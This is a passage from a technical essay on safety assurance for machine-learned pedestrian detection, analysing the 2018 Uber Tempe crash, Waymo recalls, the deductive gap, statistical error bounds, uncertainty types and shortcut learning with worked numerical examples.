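The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, when it was too late to steer around her. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Since it could not, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

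The withheld braking made less difference than one might expect. By a rough calculation, if the software had begun to brake at once, with deceleration building up at its limit of 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised this limit to 20 m/s³, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives an impact at about 24 mph.

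The seconds lost before that mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which could anticipate jaywalking and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In the simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Because Uber had changed several things, the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

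### Sorting the causes

The missing provision for jaywalking looks like requirements underspecification, because the design left out a use case that belonged to the task. But Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasional encounters with people crossing between intersections, and their training covered such situations. The software did not reflect this knowledge, which resembles the semantic gap. The case could also count as a deductive gap in the wide sense, if the engineers assumed pedestrians would cross at crosswalks. Choosing between these classifications would require Uber's internal requirements and a record of what its engineers believed.

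The discarded positions are a much clearer example of a deductive gap. The software treated an object as new when its class changed, which is wrong whenever the classifier changes its output for the same object. This assumption was part of the design of the path prediction, and Uber removed it after the crash. It had little to do with learning, since a programmer could write the same rule into any tracking software.

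Even so, it is hard to say whether the mistake lies in the description or the realization. The engineers who designed the path prediction used the rule to realize a higher requirement, such as predicting where road users will go, but for a programmer who received the finished design, the rule was part of the specification. Every layer in the V-model specifies the one below it, so the boundary between the semantic gap and the narrow deductive gap depends on the layer at which one starts.

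The changing classifications most closely match the problem Gauerhof, Munk and Burton had in mind. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian, then 26 per cent in the next, almost identical frame, where it rates a road sign as more likely. If Uber had specified and collected enough examples of people pushing bicycles, the misclassification would be a deductive gap in the narrow sense and a performance insufficiency in ISO's terms. If nobody had specified such people, it would be another case like the firefighter. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is a challenge for any automated driving system, so its analysis does not show which explanation is correct.

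None of the three causes, as the 2018 paper defines them, fits the withheld braking. Uber had explicitly and precisely specified what the software should do in an emergency, and the software did it, but the specification was wrong. According to the NTSB, the strategy relied on the assumption that an attentive operator would recognize the hazard and take over in time. That assumption makes the case a deductive gap in the wide sense, but Gauerhof, Munk and Burton begin their argument about the deductive gap only after the specification is settled. They could answer that a specification with such a rule did not capture the intended functionality. But if every wrong requirement counts as underspecification, the term can no longer be used to distinguish a missing case from a bad decision.

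Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency brake during automated driving, because the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other and the car's brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber removed this protection to solve a technical problem. People can make a bad trade-off like this even when they have understood and described the task correctly.

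The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. These failures lie outside the scheme of Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, which was meant for arguing about a single function in a car. ISO's concept, the safety of the intended functionality, is wider because it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by people. An operator who stops watching a system that rarely fails is a foreseeable problem, and the NTSB cites decades of research on it.

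### A change that made an old rule dangerous

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by the driverless-taxi company Waymo with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a comparable cause. Some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, but its cars had received 12 citations for it.

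The software contained a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had not caused this behaviour until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on. As in Tempe, the error came from combining a prediction about another road user with a rule that seemed reasonable on its own. The rule and the prediction method might both have passed separate tests.

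The conflict between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way suggests requirements underspecification, because the software needed a clear priority between the two. However, the trigger was a change in another part of the software, and Gauerhof, Munk and Burton discuss the effects of changed parameters under the deductive gap. Waymo's remedy stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. If the older version had behaved well only because its predictions rarely brought the two rules into conflict, its behaviour was acceptable by chance, and its engineers could not have known this from its good record.

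In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. Only a failure of recognition would point to the detector, and the remedy does not show whether recognition was at fault because it changed both recognition and priorities. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected potentially impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road but only slowed down, so better detection would not have helped. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a final remedy.

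### When the distinction helps

The division is most useful during development, because engineers need different sources of information to find each of the three causes. To find missing use cases, they need to look outside the project, for instance in accident databases, or talk to people who know the streets. To find a semantic gap, they could give the labelling instructions to people who have not worked on the project and see whom they mark as a pedestrian. Neither check shows what the network has learned from correct labels, so engineers also have to examine the network itself.

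The division can help engineers avoid repairing a failure only at the level where it appeared. If a detector misses firefighters, adding pictures of them may fix the current network. But if the specification still doesn't mention firefighters, the next team may again leave them out of its data and tests.

The deductive gap becomes only a label when the records needed to choose between the causes are missing, or when the choice would not change the repair. Uber's software, for example, treated a reclassified object as a new one and discarded its earlier positions. The engineers needed to know this to fix the software, but the repair was the same whether they called the rule a faulty specification or a faulty realization.

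## Why learned functions are said to differ: intrinsic uncertainty

Uber's engineers could find the rule that discarded a reclassified object's earlier positions because somebody had written it, but a neural network that keeps changing its classification of a person contains no comparable rule. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton say the deductive gap differs for machine learning because of its "intrinsic uncertainty". They don't define the term, but they use it for uncertainty that comes from the implementation rather than the surroundings, and they attribute it to machine learning producing functions that nobody has explicitly programmed.

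Their reasons are scattered through the paper, but they amount to an argument in four steps:

1. When a programmer writes a function, engineers can trace its assumptions to the requirements and the code.
2. In machine learning, a training algorithm sets the parameters from examples.
3. A learned function therefore depends on some assumptions that nobody made and nobody wrote down.
4. So the deductive gap of a learned function differs in kind from that of ordinary software.

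If the gap differed only in degree, engineers could keep their methods and apply them more thoroughly. A difference in kind would mean that some of these methods cannot work at all.

### Tracing an assumption through code

Gauerhof states the first premise more directly in her later dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. She writes that learned functions lack traceability between requirements and lines of code, and proposes explicit links between the products of each development stage to make up for it.

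A reviewer who finds the number 17 in the emergency brake's code can ask where it came from and trace it through the stopping-distance calculation to the assumed deceleration of 8 m/s². Nobody can give the reviewer a similar explanation for a weight of 0.031 among the millions in a network, because training arrived at that value in many small steps, each of which depended on the other weights and on the images in use at the time.

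But the premise describes only the best ordinary software. Poddey and colleagues count written code among the models that simplify reality, and hold that such models usually contain implicit assumptions, some of which developers make without realising it. A reviewer can trace the number 17 back to 8 m/s² only if someone kept the calculation, and even then has to think of wet roads to see what is wrong with it. Written code is therefore harder to review than the premise suggests, but it does give a reviewer a place to start asking questions, which a single weight does not.

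### What training assumes

The second premise is correct only for the weights, because people choose the images, the labels, the loss and the structure of the network. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) treats the selected data as an implicit specification, which engineers have to justify as they would a written one. These choices involve at least five assumptions.

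Developers assume that the data are representative, which means that they reflect whatever the system is sensitive to. For a radar, engineers know much of this from physics before they collect any data. But training determines what a network is sensitive to, so developers have to collect the images before they know exactly what the images need to represent.

The labels also have to be correct. Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling can produce many errors, and that these may affect some kinds of input more than others. If labellers often overlook people in dark clothing at night, for example, training penalises the network for detecting the people they missed. If the test images are mislabelled in the same way, the test also counts these correct detections as false positives.

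Another assumption is that a lower loss means a safer detector. With the loss −log *p*, a pedestrian far away on the pavement counts as much as a child directly in front of the car. If a change in the model's weights raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 for 30 distant pedestrians but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.05 for the child, the loss falls by about 3.5 for the distant pedestrians and rises by about 2.9 for the child. The total is lower, so by this measure the detector has improved, although it now misses the child. Developers can make nearby pedestrians count more in the loss, but they must then assume how much more.

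The model class, which is the set of all functions that a network of a given structure can compute with different weights, must also suit the task. A network that receives only single frames cannot use movement to distinguish a person from a life-size photograph on the side of a bus, whatever its weights. A very flexible model has the opposite problem, overfitting.

Finally, developers assume that the function will be used under the same conditions in which they collected the data. Mathematical guarantees for learning typically require enough independent samples from the same distribution as the cases in use. According to Burton and Herd, the data often don't meet these requirements in practice. Even if the conditions match at first, they may change after the car goes on sale.

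People make all five of these assumptions, whether or not they notice, and could write them down, which counts against the third premise. A better example in support of that premise is the network that learned to recognise firefighters by the fire engine beside them. Nobody on the project believed that firefighters always stand beside fire engines, but the learned function uses the engine as a shortcut, so it works only when one is there.

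Poddey and colleagues use "assumption" to mean any condition under which a new description matches the old one, whether or not anyone believes it. In this sense the third premise is true.

Ordinary software can also depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. The emergency brake stops the car in time only if the car can decelerate at 7.5 m/s² or more. An engineer can calculate that figure from the formula for stopping distance, without a test drive, but nobody can calculate from a network's weights that it needs a fire engine in the picture to recognise firefighters. To discover this, someone has to show the network firefighters without fire engines, and will usually do so only after suspecting a problem.

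### Expected and empirical error

Perhaps engineers do not need to know these conditions if they can measure how often the function fails. Let *f* be the network, *x* an image and *y* the correct answer. The expected error is the probability that the network is wrong about a case drawn at random from those it will meet in use:

*R*(*f*) = P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*)

The empirical error *R̂*(*f*) is the fraction of *n* collected images on which it is wrong. Engineers want to know the first figure but can observe only the second. On the training images, the empirical error is usually too optimistic because of overfitting. On separate test images, it is a fair estimate if certain conditions hold, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far off it is likely to be:

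P(|*R̂*(*f*) − *R*(*f*)| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

For 95 per cent confidence, one sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the margin:

*ε* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*))

With 10,000 test images, *ε* is 0.0136, so the measured error and the true error differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. If the network is wrong on 200 of the images, its measured error is 2.0 per cent and its true error is unlikely to exceed 3.4 per cent.

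Nothing in this formula describes the network, so the margin is the same for a network with ten weights, a network with a billion, or a program written by hand. If "intrinsic uncertainty" only meant not knowing a function's average failure rate, engineers could reduce it by testing the function, without understanding it.

The 1.4-point margin holds only if developers fix the network before they look at the test results and the images are independent of each other. If developers try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best, the margin has to hold for all 100 at once, which increases it to 2.0 points. Independence is also hard to get from video, since 10,000 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover less than six minutes. If the frames come from 100 independent scenes of 100 frames each, and the network is always right or always wrong throughout a scene, the test has only 100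 independent observations and the margin is 13.6 points. Even a margin of 1.4 points is far too wide to confirm that a failure is as rare as it must be when only very rare failures are acceptable.

### When the mix of cases changes

The bound also requires the test images to come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Suppose that 1 per cent of the test images show pedestrians at dusk, and that the network is wrong on 40 per cent of these and on 1.62 per cent of the others. The total error is

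0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1.62% ≈ 2.0%

The manufacturer then sells the car in a place where 20 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians happen at dusk. Without any change in the network, the error becomes

0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 1.62% ≈ 9.3%

This is far above the 3.4 per cent that the test seemed to allow. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but only for the mix of cases in the test. The error rises above that limit once dusk makes up about 5 per cent of encounters. A million images from the same source would shrink the margin to 0.14 percentage points, but the error in the new place would still be 9.3 per cent.

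Engineers who had counted the dusk images separately could have predicted the increase. With only 100 such images, the same bound would have put the error at dusk anywhere from about 26 to 54 per cent, but even the lower figure would have been a clear warning. The prediction assumes that dusk in the new place looks like dusk in the test, and the engineers would have needed to think of dusk as a separate group.

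Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation an "assurance gap". They describe its causes using the economist Sheila Dow's hierarchy of uncertainty. The first level is randomness with a known spread. The second concerns the strength of a belief given the evidence, for which they use confidence intervals such as the 1.4 points. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes.

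In the dusk example, the test gives a very precise result at the second level, but the problem is at the third level because the test contains so few dusk images. If nobody knows that lighting affects the network, the problem is at the fourth level. Burton and Herd consider the assurance gap particularly sensitive to these two upper levels, where engineers increasingly have to rely on judgement instead of calculation.

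Changes in the mix of cases can mislead the testers of ordinary software in the same way. If only 1 per cent of the emergency brake's test runs took place on wet roads, its overall result would be a poor guide to its performance in a rainy country. But its engineers could predict from the stopping-distance formula that wet roads form a separate group of cases, while a network's developers have no formula that identifies dusk as one.

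### Noise, missing knowledge and confidence

An error rate describes a whole population of images, but a car has to make a decision about each image, so engineers would like to know how uncertain each answer is. Researchers commonly distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data. At dusk, for example, a distant pedestrian and a post may produce the same few grey pixels, and more such images would not help anyone tell them apart. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training images contain no firefighters.

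The network's confidence score is distinct from intrinsic uncertainty and may be high even if the image is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. The network is *calibrated* if the score matches the actual probability that an answer is correct, so that, for example, 90 per cent of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. The pedestrian detector is in effect required to be calibrated.

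Calibration is also a property of a population, so a detector can be calibrated overall but overconfident for one group. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 detections a score of 0.9 and 9,000 of them are correct, which makes it perfectly calibrated at this score. Yet 100 of these detections may come from dusk images, with only 60 correct, while 8,940 of the other 9,900 are correct. A pedestrian detection at dusk with a score of 0.9 then has only a 60 per cent chance of being correct. If dusk images come to supply 20 per cent of the detections with this score, only about 84 per cent of those detections will be correct. The planning software keeps a larger safety distance when confidence is low, but it would not do so here because the score would still be 0.9.

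*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that measuring missing knowledge directly and collecting more data wherever it is large can fail even in a very simple problem. There are two places, 0 and 1, and all training examples come from place 0, where the labels are coin tosses. At place 1 the label is always the same, but nobody knows which one. A single example from place 1 would reveal it, while a million more from place 0 would not help.

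Someone who knew the fixed label would not have this uncertainty, so it isn't noise. It also doesn't fit the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data reduce. Young therefore distinguishes missing knowledge that more data of the same kind can supply from missing knowledge that requires data from elsewhere.

In practice, the boundary is gradual. If one training image in 100,000 shows the decisive situation, a collection of 10,000 images has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Young proves that the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the share of informative cases, so cases that are ten times rarer require about ten times as much data.

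A common way to estimate missing knowledge is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. Young tested this with eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-place problem. The true value of the missing knowledge was 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout training, but the estimate from the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 later. The networks agreed because training had led them all to the same cautious answer of about 50 per cent, not because they had learned anything about place 1.

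That answer shows that something is uncertain, but engineers who relied on the disagreement would mistake the uncertainty for noise and see no reason to collect data from the other place. Checking calibration would not reveal the mistake, because over many problems of this kind the label at place 1 would be "yes" half the time, which makes 50 per cent a calibrated answer.

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton list uncertainty calculations among the evidence for their claim that developers understand what influences the network. If the calculation uses disagreement between networks, Young's result is a reason to treat a low value with caution, because that value could support a misleading argument. The two-place problem is artificial, however, so it shows only that the failure is possible, not how often it affects pedestrian detectors.

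### Doubts about the distinction

Other researchers doubt that uncertainty divides into these two kinds. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which normally counts as random, although someone who knew the exact physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. Whether the uncertainty is noise or missing knowledge therefore depends on the model one uses to analyse the toss. Likewise, the grey pixels at dusk are noise for an engineer who has to work with this camera, but adding a heat sensor might make it easy to tell the pedestrian from the post.

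*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary is a decision about where to stop refining a model, not a property of the world. It adds *ontological* uncertainty, which is about whether the variables and categories are adequate. For instance, if a detector's categories are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", more images will not settle how to classify a woman pushing a bicycle. Somebody has to decide which category she belongs in or change the categories.

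Researchers disagree even about the meaning of "epistemic". Some measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining plausible models disagree, others by how many such models there are. If the evidence has left only two models, one certain that there is a pedestrian and the other certain that there is not, epistemic uncertainty is very high by the first measure but low by the second. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that such conflicts between definitions arise even in simple examples.

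Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, may refer to the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. They also warn against confusing a model's own uncertainty with its accuracy, since a model can be certain and wrong.

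For a safety engineer, these disputes matter less than what would reduce the uncertainty, which might be more images, different images, another sensor or a new category. If none of these is practical, the car has to drive more cautiously. The engineer cannot choose among these options just by classifying the uncertainty as "aleatoric", "epistemic" or "intrinsic".

### A deterministic function that nobody can predict

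The word "intrinsic" can also mislead, because it suggests that the uncertainty is inside the network. Once training is over, the weights are normally fixed, and the same image produces the same output every time, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat even training as deterministic, with the data and the starting value of the random number generator as its inputs. On this view, the uncertainty is the engineers', because they don't know what the function will do with images they have not tried.

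Engineers cannot test a learned function on every possible input. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A hand-written program that takes the same image as input has just as many possible inputs, but if its rules are simple enough, engineers can reason about large sets of images at once, as the stopping-distance formula lets them do for speeds and road surfaces.

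Because the function is deterministic, its errors are also systematic. A network with an error rate of 2 per cent may recognise most people in every frame and miss one particular person in all of them, so the rate is not each pedestrian's chance of being missed each time. For this reason, Poddey and colleagues contrast the effects of the deductive gap with random hardware errors. A spare memory cell can protect against the random failure of another, but a second copy of the same network would make the same mistake on the same image, as would the network in every other car of that model.

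### Kind or degree

Poddey and colleagues regard the deductive gap that results from learning as comparable to any other, and require similar validation. This seems right for the five assumptions of training, since engineers can state them and look for evidence, as they would for a car's deceleration. It is harder to see how this applies to the dependence on the fire engine, because nobody can provide evidence for a condition they don't know exists.

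Learning from examples does not always hide such conditions, however. Suppose the engineers of the emergency brake had measured 50 stops on a dry track and set the deceleration to the average, 8 m/s². They would have fitted a parameter to data, as training does, and the data would not have represented wet roads. But because the parameter would still have a meaning, anyone who reads "deceleration" could ask on which roads the figure is true. The individual weights of a large network have no such meaning.

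Burton and Herd report that an earlier project produced a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function. The project could use properties of the model and its environment that were known with high certainty. They attribute the difficulty of making such arguments to the complexity of the environment, the task and the model, and so not to learning alone. Conversely, a hand-written pedestrian detector with thousands of rules about edges and colours that several teams had adjusted over the years might be almost as hard to analyse as a neural network.

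Comparing a learned pedestrian detector with ordinary braking software means comparing a hard task with an easier one, as well as two ways of making a function. Engineers turn to machine learning largely because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton rule out formal verification of their detector partly because it is difficult to describe all the images it might receive. Those images would be just as difficult to describe if a programmer had written the detector.

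The third premise holds, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Learned and hand-written functions can both depend on a condition that nobody stated, and the result is the same if the condition fails. They differ in how hard the condition is to find, which is a matter of degree. For a large perception network, the difference is big enough to change the work, because engineers have to discover by experiment what they could often calculate for simpler software. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton were therefore right to ask developers to look inside the detector as well as at its error rate. Their reasons are much weaker for a small learned function whose parameters people can interpret, but nearly as strong for a hand-written program that nobody understands any more.

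## Features learned wrongly

Many wrongly learned features predict the label in the collected data but not under the conditions of use. Researchers call them shortcuts or spurious features. For example, a network may learn to recognise firefighters by the fire engine beside them. The network has learned a real pattern in its training images, and the mistake lies in how people collected them, perhaps by taking them from news reports about fires. Such features have a cause that people can identify, whereas others arise arbitrarily and correspond to nothing physical.

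### Wrong by what standard

A shortcut is a good feature by the standard of the loss, because it helps to predict the labels, so it can only be wrong by some other standard. Researchers use several. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, judge a feature by the true labelling rule, to which a shortcut is irrelevant. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, require that a shortcut have no causal relationship to the class. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a statistical criterion, under which a shortcut and the label are dependent in the training data but not in the test data.

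These standards can conflict. An umbrella in a picture is relevant to whether it is raining, and rain causes people to open umbrellas, but some people use them against the sun. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore also counts patterns as spurious when they are relevant but not generally reliable.

For a safety engineer, the statistical criterion is the most useful if "test data" means the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose a transport vehicle works only in a factory hall where barriers keep people on striped walkways. Stripes on the floor are a reasonable cue for detecting people as long as the barriers stay in place. If the owner moves the vehicle to a hall without walkways, the same feature becomes wrong even though the network's weights have not changed. Whether a feature is wrong therefore depends on what the system is for and where it will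 operate.

### Zebra stripes and body shape

A small example shows how a shortcut can pass every ordinary test. Half the images in a collection contain a pedestrian. Zebra stripes appear behind 95 per cent of the pedestrians and in 5 per cent of the other images, because the team recorded most pedestrians at crossings. A second cue, body shape, is correct for 90 per cent of the images with a pedestrian and 90 per cent of those without. Within each class, the two cues are independent.

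The best classifier for these data adds up the evidence from the cues as log-odds, the logarithm of how much more often a cue occurs with a pedestrian than without one:

stripes: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

body shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

An absent cue shifts the sum *s* by the same amount as a present one, but in the opposite direction. The classifier turns *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and reports a pedestrian if the probability exceeds 0.5.

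| Stripes | Body shape | Sum | Probability of a pedestrian | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5.14 | 0.99 | Pedestrian |
| Yes | No | 0.75 | 0.68 | Pedestrian |
| No | Yes | −0.75 | 0.32 | No pedestrian |
| No | No | −5.14 | 0.01 | No pedestrian |

When a clearly shaped pedestrian is away from a crossing, the classifier gives a probability of 0.32 and classifies the image as having no pedestrian. Body shape never changes the classification, which depends only on the stripes. The classifier is still right 95 per cent of the time on a test set from the same source. If that set has 10,000 images, 5,000 show pedestrians, and the classifier misses the 250 who are not in front of stripes. On a country road without crossings, it would miss every pedestrian, while a classifier using only body shape would detect 90 per cent of them.

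Checking calibration would not help either. Of the collected images with a body shape and no stripes, 32 per cent contain a pedestrian, so the predicted probability is correct for these data.

The invalid assumption is that pedestrians stand in front of zebra stripes as often on the road as in the collection. It enters at the step from the written specification to the sample data. The requirement to detect pedestrians, the labels and the training program may all be correct. This makes the example a deductive gap even in the narrow sense that Gauerhof, Munk and Burton use.

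Lowering the threshold would be a poor fix. At 0.3, the classifier would report the pedestrian whose body shape it detects away from the crossing, but its false alarms on the test set would rise from 5 to 14.5 per cent of the images without a pedestrian. Collecting different images works better. The team does not have to remove the correlation completely, because body shape determines the classifier's report once it is a more reliable cue than stripes. If stripes appeared behind 80 per cent of pedestrians and in 20 per cent of other images, the same pedestrian would get a probability of 0.69.

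### Why training adopts the shortcut

In this example, with the loss −log *p*, the best classifier using only body shape has an average loss of 0.33. The best one using only stripes has a loss of 0.20, and the best one using both has a loss of 0.12. A training program that lowers the loss will therefore give weight to the stripes unless it is also instructed to leave them out.

The order of learning can make matters worse. For a classifier of this kind, each training step changes a cue's weight in proportion to the average of

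(*y* − *p*) × *c*

where *y* is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, *p* is the predicted probability, and *c* is +1 if the cue is present and −1 if it is absent. Before training, *p* is 0.5 for every image, and the average is 0.45 for stripes and 0.40 for body shape. Once the classifier has learned the stripes, most of its answers are nearly right, so *y* − *p* is small for most images. The average for body shape is then only 0.076, less than a fifth of what it was. A network can find stripes with a simple filter for light and dark edges, but it may need several layers to compute a body shape. By the time it could start to build the harder feature, there may be little left to gain from it.

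Kirichenko and colleagues studied this preference for simple features with images that Shah and colleagues had used in 2020. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half shows something harder to tell apart, such as a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied on the digit alone. Its accuracy was 0 per cent on the worst group of test images, in which the halves conflict.

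When the two features agreed in 99 or 95 per cent of the training images, the networks learned the harder feature well, although they did not always use it. A few exceptions in the data can therefore make a large difference, but a dataset lacks them if nobody thinks to look for them.

Networks tend to prefer simple features, but this depends on the data and the network, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) still describes the understanding of why shortcut learning occurs as incomplete. The argument from the loss does not depend on this preference. Even a network that learned both cues at the same speed would end up giving more weight to the stripes.

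### Overfitting, underfitting and wrong labels

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, warn that complex models can rely too much on certain features if the data contain too little variation, and call this "over-fitting". The 2018 paper was more careful, with separate validation targets for overfitting, underfitting and whether the learned features are sufficient. The separation matters because each fault shows up in a different place:

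| Fault | Errors on the training images | Errors on new images from the same source | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Many | Many | The training error |
| Overfitting | Few | Many | An ordinary test set |
| Shortcut | Few | Few | Images in which the cue and the label come apart |
| Systematically wrong labels | Few, if one trusts the labels | Few, if one trusts the labels | Independent relabelling |

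More images from the same source usually reduce overfitting, but they would not change the correlation between pedestrians and zebra stripes. A larger network can fix underfitting but may be just as likely to learn the shortcut. Wrong labels differ from overfitting, underfitting and shortcuts because the network may have learned exactly what the labellers taught it, as with the unmarked firefighters.

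Several faults can occur together, and the cause is rarely clear from the error alone. If a system fails to detect a pedestrian away from a crossing, it may have learned a shortcut that relies on the crossing, but the person may also have been too small or too dark to detect.

### Recurring errors in street videos

The pedestrian detector that Gauerhof and colleagues tested in 2020 illustrates this difficulty. They trained the detector, a small convolutional network, on JAAD, a public collection of 346 video clips filmed from cars in North America and Europe. It was meant for a hypothetical car that would stop at pedestrian crossings in the UK, by day and in changing weather. At 60 km/h the car would need about 50 metres to stop comfortably, so the detector had to recognise pedestrians at that distance.

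The video collection was compared with what the task required before the network's errors were considered. It contained no British crossings, although some of the foreign ones were similar. It also had no fog, running pedestrians, people with umbrellas, people with disabilities or people with different skin colours. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, and the vast majority of videos came from a single location. Each of these omissions could have let the network learn a shortcut, though none proves that it did. For example, training on a background that hardly ever changes doesn't teach a network to ignore it.

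The detector missed pedestrians much more often when they appeared small in the image. Gauerhof and colleagues measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over different detection thresholds. For fully visible people, it was 46.8 per cent at a height of 50 to 75 pixels, 20.2 per cent at 75 to 100 pixels and 8.0 per cent at 100 to 200 pixels. The task may also involve people who appear smaller than this. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example of the child on the road, an adult 1.75 metres tall would be 35 pixels tall when 50 metres away.

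In a related study that year, Gauerhof and three co-authors looked for errors that recurred from frame to frame. Consecutive frames differ little, so they reasoned that a long run of errors might point to something systematic that the network had learned. They marked every frame of eight test videos as correct or wrong, then inspected the wrong sequences by hand and sorted the errors into ten categories:

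- The detector missed a partly hidden pedestrian.
- It missed a fully visible one.
- It missed a "camouflaged" one, who hardly stood out from the background.
- Its box was shifted from the labelled position.
- The label was missing.
- It reported a random object as a pedestrian.
- It reported a signpost, lamppost, traffic light or barrier pole.
- It reported a tree or branches.
- It reported a statue.
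- It detected the same pedestrian twice.

In a group of videos from a car park and a mall, most errors came from a snowy day. Gauerhof and her co-authors attributed most of these errors to two people who contrasted little with their surroundings, one at the entrance of the mall and the other near the car. The miss rates also cast doubt on snow as the cause. In snowy conditions, the detector missed 39.3 per cent of the fully visible people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, a lower rate than in the collection as a whole. This comparison covers only snow on the ground, as the collection had no falling snow.

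In a street video, the detector repeatedly reported a row of statues as pedestrians. It relied on a human outline, which is a feature one would want it to use, though this reliance could also be called a shortcut. The network may have lacked examples that would have taught it to use other features as well, such as skin or clothing. Its errors on poles and trees could have a similar explanation. For the shifted boxes, the study found that the detector's box often fitted the person better than the label did, so at least two of the ten categories, shifted boxes and missing labels, concern the labelling.

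Gauerhof and her co-authors proposed adding images of trees, poles and other problematic objects to the training data, but did not report training a network on them to test whether the errors disappeared. The causes they suggested are therefore hypotheses, based on eight videos sorted by hand. The method is still useful for finding possible causes, because a total error rate would not have revealed the problem with statues. Confirming a shortcut requires changing the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the image the same, or training the network on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

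### Tags, tokens and surgical ink

Researchers in other fields had already found shortcuts with clearer origins. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag on some horse pictures. DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on signs of where an image came from, such as text markings, and did worse on images from other hospitals.

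Kirichenko and colleagues describe an earlier case in which networks for recognising pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-rays. Le and colleagues mention a melanoma classifier with nearly 100 per cent accuracy that was sensitive to surgical markings on the skin. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions, so the ink reflects a doctor's judgement. A network that uses it may perform very well in a hospital test but be of little help with a patient whom no doctor has examined.

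The photographer who signed the pictures, the hospital that placed its tokens, and the doctor who marked a lesion each had a good reason for doing so. The invalid assumption arose later, when other people treated the images as examples of horses or diseases and nothing else.

### Invisible camera traces

A person could see the cues in these examples, but *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that people usually can't see. When a camera or a program saves an image, it leaves faint traces of its settings in the pixels, such as the strength of JPEG compression. If images of some classes tend to come from certain cameras or have certain settings, a network can use these traces to predict the class.

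To test this, they recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied the probability that an image received its class's setting rather than a random one. They then trained the same type of network on each version of the collection.

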